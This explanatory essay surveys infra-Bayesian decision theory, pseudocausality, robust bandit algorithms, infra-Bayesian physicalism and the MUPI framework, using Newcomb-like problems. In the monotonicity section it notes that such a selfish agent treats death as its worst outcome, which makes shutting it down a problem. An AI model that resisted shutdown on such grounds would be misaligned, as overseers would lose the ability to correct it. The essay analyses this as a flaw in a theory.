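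Kosoy replied that the encoding is a detail, and that the important question is what an agent can learn. CDT and EDT assume the agent already knows how the world works, in whatever form the theory requires. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary reinforcement learner that plays a Newcomb-like game repeatedly. It solves the original Newcomb's problem but doesn't converge to the best reward in every game of this kind. An infra-Bayesian learner provably converges to the best reward under a condition called pseudocausality.

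The standard for learning is regret, the difference between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. Suppose the agent's list of hypotheses includes the Newcomb hypothesis from the table, and perhaps also one on which the box could be empty whatever the agent does. The results of a long run of two-boxing would fit both. But to have low regret if the Newcomb hypothesis is true, the agent must earn close to $1,000,000 a round, so it has to take one box often enough to find out whether doing so earns that much.

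I think the critic is right about a single game, where the designer supplies the dependence between choice and prediction, much as a person draws the graph for functional decision theory (FDT). In a repeated game, the designer only has to include a suitable hypothesis among many others, and the agent selects among them from experience. That is progress on the problem of where counterfactuals come from, but it doesn't help with a choice that an agent faces only once and can't relate to anything it has learned.

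Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to FDT that has the advantage of being runnable as code. FDT does better on one of her examples, Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Leong also used.

### Pseudocausality and the transparent boxes

In the transparent version, Omega fills the big box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box on seeing it full. A policy therefore has two parts, what to do if the big box is empty and what to do if it is full:

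| If empty | If full | Omega predicted one box on seeing it full | Omega predicted two boxes on seeing it full |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| both | one | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| one | both | highest reward | $0 |
| both | both | highest reward | $1,000 |

The best policies take only the big box when it is full, since a correct prediction then earns the agent $1,000,000. But in the second row, Omega wrongly predicts two-boxing and leaves the big box empty, so the agent never sees it full and nothing tests the prediction. The agent can't rule this case out as a contradiction, so its worst case is $1,000, the same as for always taking both boxes. It is therefore indifferent between the two, and it expects to find the big box empty whatever it does.

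Kosoy and Appel call the missing condition pseudocausality. Informally, what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. More exactly, a problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal if it agrees with π* in every situation that can arise when the agent follows π. The transparent-box problem violates this condition. An agent that always takes both boxes only sees an empty box, and there it acts like the optimal policy in the second row. The two policies differ only when the box is full, which this agent never sees, yet always taking both boxes earns $1,000 and the optimal policy earns $1,000,000.

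Infra-Bayesianism has no trouble with the same boxes if Omega instead responds to what the agent would do on seeing the big box empty. Suppose Omega leaves the big box empty only if it predicts that the agent would then take both. An agent that would take just the empty box can't be shown an empty one, because its choice would prove Omega wrong. So it finds the box full, takes both, and leaves with $1,001,000.

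A little noise also removes the difficulty. Suppose that when Omega predicts two-boxing, it still fills the box 1% of the time. A wrong prediction about the agent in the second row now has a 1% chance of being exposed. If exposure brings an infinite reward, a wrong prediction has infinite expected value, so the worst case is a correct prediction and the agent gets its $1,000,000.

In Gelb's version the best outcome is finite, and noise helps only over many rounds. If an exposed prediction counts as $1,001,000, the most the agent can get, then the second policy's worst case in a single round is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, the same as for always taking both boxes. Over two rounds, the chance that wrong predictions escape exposure falls to 0.99², and the second policy's worst case rises to $20,900 a round, while always taking both boxes stays at $11,000. After about 690 rounds,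 persistent wrong predictions are no worse for the agent than correct ones. More generally, a theorem in the same post shows that for any pseudocausal problem, the best worst-case result in the infra-Bayesian model approaches the best result in the real problem as the agent gives more and more weight to the future.

If the world has no noise, the agent can add some by occasionally doing the opposite of what it intended. Kosoy told AXRP that this works but that she saw no deep philosophical justification for it, except that learning agents often have to explore anyway. Another method assigns infinitesimal probabilities to events that never happen, but this makes the mathematics much more complicated.

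Kosoy has also argued that an agent shouldn't be expected to succeed in the noiseless case, because a learner that sees something its hypothesis rules out completely should discard that hypothesis and rely on others. A fully updateless agent would keep following the policy that was best according to the discarded hypothesis, which Kosoy considers too updateless. Yudkowsky and Soares had left the definition of a fair problem informal, and she would make pseudocausality part of it. The critic still expected a good learner to solve such problems, and Kosoy replied that an impossibility theorem probably exists. She later noted that the fairness condition is different in infra-Bayesian physicalism, where hypotheses also concern computations.

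### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner in May 2026. One of their tests is a small Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor:

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both | 11 | 1 |

The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. The predictor reads p and has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. It predicts one-boxing with probability q = p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so q equals p when α is 1 and equals 0.5, a random guess, when α is 0.5.

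The agent's program switches from two-boxing to one-boxing when α passes 0.55. This threshold follows from the payoffs. An agent that always takes one box is predicted correctly with probability α and expects 10α. One that always takes both expects 11(1 − α) + α = 11 − 10α. The two are equal when 20α = 11, which gives α = 0.55. Mixing doesn't help, because the expected reward for any p works out to

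11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

This rises with p above the threshold and falls with p below it. At the threshold every policy earns 5.5.

Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that in this setting there is nothing to learn. Because this predictor does make mistakes, the program recalculates its behavior for each candidate policy instead of using the encoding in which wrong predictions earn the highest reward. With everything known, there is only one case to consider, so the agent maximizes an ordinary expected value. Aryal and colleagues say that the agent one-boxes for the correct reason, unlike an EDT agent, but an EDT agent would compare the same two numbers for the two pure policies. The experiment confirms that the code works, but it is no evidence that an infra-Bayesian agent can learn a counterfactual.

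Their trap experiments do involve learning, and they give an idea of how much reward an agent loses by being cautious. One slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another pays 1 with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better machine also sometimes makes the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which machine is better but plans for the worst case about whether the world is risky.

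| Share of risky worlds | Bayesian's prior for a risky world | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

These figures are for a Bayesian that always takes the action it currently rates highest. With a badly wrong prior, it met a catastrophe in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's. Its regret of 39.6 came from 99 plays on the worse machine, each adding 0.4. But it met no catastrophes in those worlds, while the Bayesian met one in 1.5% of runs. Which agent is better depends on how far one trusts the prior, and the experiment did not test a safe world in which the Bayesian wrongly expects a catastrophe.

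### What can such an agent learn?

Kosoy worked out a theory of learning for the simplest setting in 2024, under the name "imprecise bandits", later changed to "robust bandits". In each round:

1. The learner picks an option, called an arm.
2. An adversary picks a probability distribution from the credal set that the true hypothesis assigns to that arm.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and receives the reward for it.

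The learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret over T rounds is T × V* minus its expected total reward, where V* is the most reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee by choosing the best arm. This benchmark is modest because it counts only guaranteed reward. Kosoy showed that, for a large class of these problems, a learner can keep regret growing no faster than in proportion to √T, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Appel and Kosoy (2025) extended regret bounds to a wider class that includes some reinforcement learning problems with several steps. Neither result came with an efficient algorithm.

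In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* gave an algorithm for a special case. Arms and outcomes are points in two balls, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on which average outcomes an arm can have. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of arm and outcome it currently considers possible. It plays the arm with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, and enlarges the ellipsoid when the average outcome falls clearly outside. The ellipsoid starts out small, so the learner at first overrates its arms. Each arm it plays either does about as well as expected or leads it to enlarge the ellipsoid, which it needs to do only about log T times in T rounds.

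A first version of the algorithm, which plays each arm for a fixed number of rounds, has regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes, improved this to √T. Over a million rounds, this reduces regret from about 10,000 to about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. No learner can do better than √T, apart from logarithmic factors.

Small generalizations make the problem NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for them unless P = NP. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general shape with flat faces, or if the constraints multiply three quantities instead of two. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy once the true hypothesis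 is known, but learning is still hard.

These results do not directly address Newcomb-like problems. An ordinary learner can solve the original Newcomb's problem by trial and error if the predictor is perfect, since one-boxing then pays more every time. Counterfactual mugging requires a model with hidden states and several steps per round. When Kosoy answered her critics, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for such models, though she thought one very likely existed. She considers it beside the point that an agent could always try whole policies one by one, since the agent would not be using any regularities in the world.

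### How strong are the guarantees?

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the technical companion to a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, concludes that the general guarantees are so far "pretty weak", although the theory may bring stronger ones closer. An infra-Bayesian agent has low regret if it does about as well as the worst case allows. If its environment is more favorable than the worst case, the agent can behave foolishly and still have low regret.

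The post illustrates this with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand. It expects everything it has no model of to go as badly as possible. One day the rain stops and the agent finds a coin. None of its hypotheses explains so much good luck, and the luck is worth more to it than an unburnt hand, so the guarantee does not prevent it from touching the stove. One could add hypotheses that limit how bad the rest of the world is on average, but the post finds no satisfactory way to specify the averaging period.

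A partial model can protect an agent where a Bayesian would have no protection. One example is the sequence with a 1 at every position that no square number above 1 divides, and a 0 everywhere else. No model with finitely many states predicts this sequence, so a Bayesian with only such models might have a bad habit that the sequence triggers. An infra-Bayesian agent can have the simple hypothesis that every position divisible by 4 or 9 holds a 0. Under this hypothesis, an adversary could put 1s at two-thirds of the positions, while the real sequence has them at about 61%. If 1s are bad for the agent, but the habit harms it more than the extra 1s would, the adversary would do best to produce the real sequence and exploit the habit. An agent with low regret therefore can't have the habit, even though it doesn't know the full pattern. It is an open question how many such hypotheses an agent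 would need in the real world.

### Would it explain Troll Bridge?

In 2021, Demski and Kosoy discussed whether infra-Bayesianism could also handle Troll Bridge. The original agent fails because it "respects logic", meaning that it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. Infra-Bayesian agents don't have to do this, and Demski didn't see how to make them do it. Kosoy asked for a case in which such an agent would fail because it didn't respect logic. Demski said he had none and didn't want to argue that the agent was defective.

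Demski complained that the agent might succeed at the Troll Bridge problem without teaching anyone anything. In the obvious version for a reinforcement learner, a troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses to explore, and Demski thought this too unlike the original to be interesting. He found it quite plausible that infra-Bayesian and other learners would cross safely, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that kept them off the bridge. But a very capable learner presumably does some logical reasoning internally, even if logic is not an explicit part of its learning algorithm, and its success would not explain how that reasoning gets past the proof that crossing is bad. Demski thought the explanation matters to anyone interested in counterfactual reasoning, though he did not claim that AI alignment needs it.

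The two also disagreed about what a theory of rational belief should demand. Demski favored logical induction, which treats beliefs as rational if no trader can exploit them. Kosoy asked why an agent should worry about trades that nobody in its environment can offer, and preferred to derive every requirement from how well the agent does. Demski granted that this was a weakness of his approach, but pointed out that Dutch book arguments keep leading to properties that seem attractive for other reasons. He suspected that a broader theory contains both approaches, perhaps a market in which each bet has separate buying and selling prices, much as a credal set gives a range of probabilities.

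Kosoy brings in mathematical uncertainty by giving the agent a computer that can run any program and treating that computer as part of the environment. The results of computations then become observations like any other, and Kosoy expects such an agent to handle the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

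## Can asking which computations a universe runs replace logical counterfactuals?

An agent with such a computer can learn what programs output, but its hypotheses still describe the world from its own point of view, as a series of actions and observations. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel proposed hypotheses about the whole universe, in which the agent is one program among others. To evaluate a policy, the agent supposes that its program gives certain outputs and asks which programs the universe would then run.

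Kosoy and Appel had a broader aim than defining logical counterfactuals. The laws of physics don't mention any particular agent, so an agent that thinks in terms of its camera needs "bridge rules" to get from particles to pixels. These rules are complicated, and they distort the agent's sense of what is simple. For example, if someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black. Nothing about this event is special in terms of physics, but it has a very short description in terms of pixels, so the agent would take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever it happens.

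### Physical states and program outputs

A hypothesis in this theory has three ingredients:

- Γ is the set of computational universes. Each one, written y, is a table that lists an output for every program.
- Φ is the set of possible physical states, written x. A state can be a whole history of the universe, and each hypothesis may describe states in its own terms.
- Θ is the hypothesis itself, a convex set of probability distributions over pairs (y, x). The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and lowering any of them gives another member of the set.

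Nearly every table in Γ is wrong about some program, so Γ is full of impossible worlds. These don't make every statement provable, because a table is only a list of outputs and has no rules of inference. Any connection between one program's output and another's, or between an output and the physical world, has to come from Θ.

The bridge transform adds a third variable, α, the set of tables that the physical facts do not rule out. A program counts as running if every table in α gives it the same output, because the physical facts then determine that output. If the tables disagree, nothing physical depends on which of them is right. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) gives the example of 7 × 9, which is not running at all only if nobody has ever entered it into a calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

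Formally, the bridge transform Br(Θ) contains every distribution θ over triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions:

1. θ(y, α, x) > 0 only if y is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, the distribution θₛ belongs to Θ, where

θₛ(y′, x) = Σ { θ(y, α, x) : s(y) = y′ and y′ is in α }

The first condition means that the physical facts never exclude the true table. The second means that if we replace the true table with any other and discard the cases where the new table conflicts with the physical facts, the hypothesis still allows what remains. We can therefore change the mathematics freely as long as we don't change anything the physical facts determine.

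### A universe with one lamp

In a simple example, there is one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and one lamp, which is on or off. One hypothesis is that the lamp is on exactly when the output is 1, and another is that the lamp is always off. Neither hypothesis restricts what the program outputs.

Take the case where the output is 0 and the lamp is off. The set α could be {0}, meaning that the program runs, or {0, 1}, meaning that it doesn't. The test switches the output to 1:

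| Triple | After the switch | Lamp shows the output | Lamp is always off |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, {0}, off) | discarded, since 1 is not in {0} | allowed | allowed |
| (0, {0, 1}, off) | (1, off) | not allowed | allowed |

If the lamp shows the output, it can't be off when the output is 1, so only the first triple remains possible and the program must be running. If the lamp is always off, both triples remain possible, so the agent can't rule out that the program is running, though it may not be.

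In an intermediate case, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.3 if it is 0. Any probability assigned to α = {0, 1} has to fit both outputs, because the test can switch it from one to the other. So at most 0.3 can go to cases where the lamp is on, and at most 0.1 to cases where it is off. The program fails to run with probability at most 0.4, the overlap between the two distributions. Kosoy and Appel prove that the overlap bounds this probability for any program with two possible outputs.

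The hypothesis must leave the output uncertain. If it fixed the output at 0, switching the output to 1 would always produce something forbidden, and the program would count as running no matter what the lamp did. When someone asked in the discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* whether ordinary probabilities would do, Kosoy answered that with them more or less every program is always running. The uncertainty has to take the form of a set of distributions.

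### How the agent finds itself

The agent's program, G, takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. The agent can get its source code by quining, as in the five-and-ten problem. The agent checks whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room by checking whether the universe runs G on the input "red room".

Suppose G raises the left or the right hand on seeing a red or a green room. Four tables are possible, one for each pair of answers. Suppose the universe contains only a red room, and the physical state records which hand goes up there. If the left hand goes up, α can contain both tables in which G answers "left" to red. These tables give different answers for green, so the universe runs the agent in a red room and need not run it in a green one, and the agent should expect to see red.

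The theory doesn't count copies, so it makes no difference whether a universe runs G once or eighty times on the same input. Kosoy defended this in an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), by asking whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors contains one copy of its program or two.

Dai had objected to updateless decision theory (UDT) because people can't read their own source code. Kosoy replies that a person can follow a procedure that has access to its own code, even without access to the code of the brain that carries it out.

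### Evaluating a policy

The agent's losses depend only on y and α, that is, on which programs run and what they output. To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps the part of the bridge transform in which G behaves as π says, and takes the worst expected loss:

L(π) = max { expected loss under θ : θ in Br(Θ), and θ gives probability only to cases in C(π) }

With several hypotheses, the agent averages these figures using its prior weights, and it chooses the policy with the lowest result.

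The simplest choice for C(π) is the set of all cases where G agrees with π on every history. This is close to UDT, but Kosoy and Appel reject it because somebody could run G with invented memories. An agent that took responsibility for what those copies do could never trust its own memory, so it couldn't learn. In their version, G has to agree with π on a history only if two things are true:

1. The universe really ran G at each earlier step of the history, and G really gave the actions that the history records.
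2. Whatever the history says the agent's computer reported is correct.

They call this definition tentative. Their one result in its favor is that a policy's value doesn't depend on what the policy would do after actions it never takes.

### Newcomb's problem

Kosoy and Appel don't work through Newcomb's problem, but their definitions imply an answer. Let the agent's loss be $1,001,000, the most it could get, minus its payout. After choosing, the agent sees its payout and writes down one bit in response, so that the universe also runs G on that observation.

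1. The predictor runs G on the choice between the boxes and fills the opaque box if the output is "one". The agent's body then runs G on the same input and acts on the output.
2. In every table where G outputs "one", the box is full and the agent receives $1,000,000. In every table where G outputs "two", the box is empty and the agent receives $1,000. The hypothesis leaves open which kind of table is right.
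3. The bridge transform says which observations the agent has. In the first case the universe must run G on a payout of $1,000,000, because the bit on the paper depends on it. In the second it must run G on a payout of $1,000.
4. Supposing a policy of one-boxing leaves only the first kind of table, and the loss is $1,000. Supposing a policy of two-boxing leaves only the second kind, and the loss is $1,000,000.

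The agent takes one box. This doesn't require assigning the highest possible reward to wrong predictions, because a single table entry determines both the prediction and the action, so no allowed state contains a wrong prediction.

Simulations can cause trouble for a selfish agent, one that cares only about its own experiences. The loss function Kosoy and Appel use for such agents depends only on the best-off copy. If the predictor's simulation went on to show the simulated agent a million dollars, that would count as one of the agent's experiences. Kosoy and Appel expected agents with other values to avoid this, but left the general problem for later.

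### Transparent boxes and other hard cases

Kosoy at first defended the infra-Bayesian agent's failure in the transparent-box problem, which isn't pseudocausal, and said her work on counterfactuals in infra-Bayesian physicalism had inclined her to that view. She corrected herself after Ogren, her spouse, pointed out that the physicalist agent behaves differently. The physicalist agent takes only the big box in a straightforward repeated version of the problem.

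The predictor runs G on the sight of a full box, so the output of that run affects the world even if the agent never sees the box full. That history contains no false memories, so the policy has to cover it. If the policy is to take both boxes when the box is full, the predictor leaves it empty. Again, the possibilities don't include a wrong prediction.

Kosoy gave two other cases in which the agent may still depart from UDT. In one, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's game. Omega fills the box only if the agent would take one box whichever button it pressed. A UDT agent takes one box. Suppose the physicalist agent's policy is to press A. A history in which it pressed B is then a false memory, and the policy doesn't constrain what G does there. In the worst case, G would take both boxes after B, which leaves the box empty whatever the agent does after A, so the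 agent may as well take both.

In the other case, the agent always sees a red light, but Omega's decision depends on what the agent would do after a green one. A UDT agent would do what Omega rewards after green, and takes both boxes after red. The physicalist agent may take both boxes after either color, because an agent that remembered a green light would conclude that its assumptions about the world were wrong. Kosoy accepts such departures from UDT so that the agent can learn.

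### Does this remove the problem?

Filan asked whether the new theory would help with logical counterfactuals. Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism already provides a notion of them, which the new theory uses. An agent that is uncertain in the right way about a program's output can suppose that the output is 0 by discarding every distribution that gives any probability to other outputs.

The theory defines what a universe runs in terms of logical counterfactuals, so it doesn't replace them. A universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program given a different output, and the hypothesis has to specify how it would look.

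The supposition also fails once the uncertainty is gone. Suppose a hypothesis says the agent's program certainly takes the $5 in the five-and-ten problem. Supposing that the program takes the $10 then leaves no distribution with nonzero total probability, so the expected loss is 0, the best possible value. The agent would then take the $10 and refute the hypothesis. This works much like the chicken rule, without being added as a separate rule. It keeps a proof about the agent's own choice from making the other option look bad, but as with the chicken rule, the agent can't accept the proof and still deliberate sensibly. Kosoy says an agent must be uncertain about its own future behavior for counterfactuals to mean anything.

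The other difficulty is dependence between different programs. Suppose that the predictor doesn't run G itself but a program Q, which might be a translation of G or a rough model of it. The table now has separate entries for Q and G, and the agent's choice depends on how the hypothesis relates them:

| What the hypothesis says about Q | Loss from one-boxing | Loss from two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Q always gives the same output as G | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
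| Q matches G with probability 99%, whatever G does | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Q could output anything, whatever G does | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

Under the first two hypotheses, the agent takes one box. Under the third, the worst case is that Q predicts two-boxing, so the agent takes both. The theory can express all three relations, including the rough model that was hard to place in a graph of computations, but it doesn't determine which is correct.

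Kosoy answers that the agent starts with a prior that favors simple hypotheses and allows any dependence or none, then uses what it observes to narrow the possibilities. For example, the agent could run Q and G on many other inputs and find that they always agree. The prior would then favor the hypothesis that they agree on every input, because it is simpler than the hypothesis that they agree only on the inputs the agent tried.

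This explains where the dependence comes from, which functional decision theory did not do. But the explanation depends heavily on a prior that favors simpler hypotheses. If G takes one box, a predictor that copies G and a predictor that always says "one" produce the same world, so no observation of this choice could distinguish them. Kosoy and Appel had not written down such a prior, and they listed a natural simplicity prior among their open problems. Kosoy told Filan that it wouldn't be hard to construct one from Turing machines that can consult an unpredictable oracle.

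They also asked whether it is an objective fact which programs a universe runs. If a hypothesis includes a mathematical fact, then under the bridge transform that fact counts as settled by the physical world, which seems to confuse what the agent knows with what the world contains. They reply that the agent is part of the world, so once it has learned the fact, the fact leaves a physical trace, and another agent that understood the first one could agree. They offer this reply tentatively and have no theorem to support it.

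### Why more computation always had to be better

In the lamp example, the agent could be sure that the program was running but never that it wasn't. This is true of the bridge transform in general, because if it allows a set α, it also allows any smaller set that still contains the true table, and a smaller set means that more programs run.

Kosoy and Appel wanted this property because any description of the world may leave something out. A universe described in terms of tennis balls may turn out to run more programs when its atoms are considered. Kosoy gave Filan the example that something smaller than quantum fields might encode a great deal of human suffering.

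For an agent that plans for the worst case, the consequences are strange. Suppose it wants the lamp's program not to run, and assigns a loss of 1 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. On both hypotheses the worst case is that the program runs, so the loss is 1 whatever the agent does, and its preference can't influence any decision. Only losses that satisfy the following condition make a difference:

if α is a subset of α′, then L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′)

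This is the monotonicity principle. Roughly, running more programs can never make things worse. If a selfish agent has only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room, then having neither must be its worst outcome and having both its best, however unpleasant one of the rooms is. For selfish agents in general, death is the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel note that this is a problem for getting such an agent to shut down. For other agents, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about, and creating another, disconnected world can never be bad.

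Most people can imagine a world worse than no world at all. Kosoy and Appel listed four possible responses, with the most plausible first:

1. People are not perfect physicalists, and may need a different theory.
2. Something is wrong with the formalism.
3. Nobody can be certain that death is the end, so a preference for death may reflect beliefs about what follows it.
4. One should accept the principle, odd as it is.

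About a year later, Kosoy still considered this the strongest objection to the theory, and every solution she knew of meant accepting something philosophically strange.

### Removing the requirement

Ogren's April 2025 post presents a solution and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The original transform, which Ogren calls "liberal", allows for extra programs running even when nothing in the hypothesis suggests they do. The new "conservative" transform starts only from the cases where α is as large as possible, so that a program runs only if the hypothesis gives a reason for it to. It then adds whatever is needed to satisfy the test of switching tables, along with all mixtures of the results.

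For the lamp that is always off, only α = {0, 1} remains. The agent can now be sure that the program isn't running, and it can prefer that the program not run. A selfish agent with several copies no longer has to judge its situation by the best-off copy alone.

Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar fix in 2021. They expected it to spoil the way the theory handles more detailed information, and in one respect it does. With the liberal transform, learning more can only rule possibilities out. Ogren gives a small example where this isn't true of the conservative transform. Suppose there are two tables and only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about which table is right wrongly concludes, with confidence, that physics has no connection with the program. If it then learns that the first table is right, it concludes that the program is running, which it had ruled out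 before.

Kosoy thinks the old principle still expresses something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that a program isn't running, and this limits the guarantees one can prove.

The change also affects the theory's main application. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* models an agent and its surroundings as one quantum system. The agent is completely uncertain about its own policy, and the bridge transform determines which copies of it exist and what they observe. Several of the proofs depend on monotonicity, so Ogren lists a version without it as a possible research direction.

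### Progress and open problems

In the same assessment, a year after the original post, Kosoy said she had found no new problems with the framework but had made little progress on the open ones, having worked mostly on bandits. The framework was still her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

The largest gap is the lack of a theory of learning. Kosoy and Appel proved no bounds on the agent's losses, though Kosoy told Filan that simple ones should be possible. For example, if an experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in at almost no loss to the agent, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. In 2025 Ogren still called the missing link to learning theory the "biggest hole". Without that link, nobody has shown that a physicalist agent would abandon a false hypothesis about an action it never takes, such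 as the belief that the $10 is worthless.

Kosoy has since sketched a definition of learning for these agents. Learning about physics by trial and error is dangerous because some mistakes are irreversible, so she has the agent learn about mathematics instead. The agent first experiments on a computer, ignoring side effects of the calculations, and then writes the program that will act in the world.

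Kosoy expects this agent to be updateless about mathematics to a limited degree. In a repeated counterfactual mugging that uses mathematical facts in place of coin flips, it would endorse paying if each round used a new fact, but not if every round reused the same one. She thinks this arguably resolves a tension Demski noticed between updatelessness and learning. She has not yet worked out exactly when the agent's behavior would approach that of a fully updateless one, or what should count as a new fact.

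## Can an agent that predicts its own actions do without logical counterfactuals?

In Kosoy's view, counterfactuals are meaningful only to an agent that is uncertain about its own future behavior. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues at Google (2025) build a decision theory on that uncertainty in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent doesn't know which program it is running. It predicts its own actions along with everything else, and it judges an action by what is probably true if it takes that action. They call the framework MUPI and argue that it achieves much of what functional decision theory (FDT) aims for without logical counterfactuals.

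The agent's hypotheses are whole universes. A universe λ is a program that generates a history of actions, observations and rewards, so it describes the agent and its surroundings together. The agent gives each universe a prior weight w(λ) and averages their predictions. An ordinary Bayesian learner updates its beliefs about the world only on what it observes. This agent also updates on what it does, by shifting weight to the universes that predicted its action. To evaluate an action a, it makes that update in advance:

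value of a = Σ w(λ | history, a) × (expected reward in λ after a)

This is conditioning, which is undefined when the agent gives an action probability 0. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. The agent meets this requirement if it gives positive probability to even one universe in which everything happens at random.

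### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma once, again with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. One agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its opponent runs the same policy, and a 20% chance that the opponent's policy is an independent draw from the same pool. It assigns probability p to its own policy cooperating. It therefore expects the opponent to cooperate with probability 0.8 + 0.2p if it cooperates itself, and 0.2p if it defects.

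| p | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.04 |
| 0.001 | 1.6004 | 1.0004 |
| 0 | undefined | 1 |

Cooperating is worth 0.6 more than defecting for every p above zero. If α is the probability that the opponent runs the same policy, this difference is 2α − 1, so the agent cooperates whenever α is above one half. It does so even if it was 99.9% sure it would defect, and then revises its prediction of its own behavior.

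At p = 0 the formula returns 0/0. The values in the table approach 1.6, which could be used in place of the undefined value, but this limit depends on the source of the small probability that remains as p approaches 0. Suppose the agent now knows that its opponent is an exact copy and is almost certain that their shared program defects. The program might cooperate after all, in which case both agents would cooperate. Or a hardware error might make one machine cooperate while the other still defects.

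| Chance that the shared program cooperates | Chance of an error in each machine | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion | 1.998 | 1.000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 0.002 | 1.000 |

In both rows, the agent is practically certain of mutual defection, but it should cooperate in one and defect in the other. The right choice depends on the ratio of the two tiny probabilities, which can stay the same while both shrink to zero. Soares and Fallenstein's agent, which treated its best action as evidence of a cosmic ray, had the same difficulty.

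### Learning that the opponent is a copy

Meulemans and colleagues also let the two agents play repeatedly, with each caring only about the current round. The agents start with the same beliefs and break ties the same way, so they always make the same move, though neither knows at first that the other is a copy.

If α starts below one half, both agents defect, but each round of matching moves is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the pool would have defected in every round so far. This history has probability m if the agents are copies and m² if they are two independent policies. The odds in favor of a copy are therefore α to (1 − α)m, and the agents switch to cooperation for good once α > (1 − α)m. With α = 0.3, this happens when m falls below 3/7. If policies that defect forever have a quarter of the pool's weight, m never falls below 0.25,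 and agents that start with α = 0.1 never cooperate.

The result therefore depends on the prior, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses justifies a large α. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. But this compares one pair of twins with one particular pair of different agents, and there are far more pairs of different agents. Even if α is only 0.01, a particular pair of twins with complex policies is far more probable than a particular pair of different agents. Simplicity is a reason to give copies some weight in the prior, but it doesn't show that α is above one half.

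Their more general result is about how strongly a prior links the agent's policy π to its environment ν. They measure this by

log [ w(π and ν together) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ]

With α = 0.8 and a policy whose prior weight is 1 in 1,000, the pair of twins has a weight of about 0.0008. That is about 800 times the 0.000001 given by multiplying the separate weights, a difference of 9.6 bits. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under the standard simplicity prior, some policies and environments have an arbitrarily strong link, whatever programming language one uses to measure simplicity. An agent with such a prior doesn't need a designer to tell it that its choices may be evidence about others.

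### The grain of truth and reflective oracles

A Bayesian learner's predictions will become accurate if its prior gives the truth positive weight, a condition called the grain of truth. Here the truth is a universe that contains the agent, and the agent's behavior depends on its prior. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies the other might follow. If agent 2 adds agent 1's actual policy to its list, agent 2's best policy may change to one that isn't on agent 1's list. When agent 1 adds that policy, agent 1's best policy may change in turn.

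Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the MUPI paper, proposed the idealized agent AIXI in 2000. AIXI fails this condition when it meets another AIXI. It considers every computable environment and favors simple ones, but AIXI itself is not computable, so the environments it considers don't include any that contain another AIXI.

Benja Fallenstein and colleagues at and around MIRI introduced a solution in 2015, called a reflective oracle. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than q?", where the program may consult the same oracle. The oracle avoids liar paradoxes by randomizing some of its answers. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle answers this query with a fair coin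 toss, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half.

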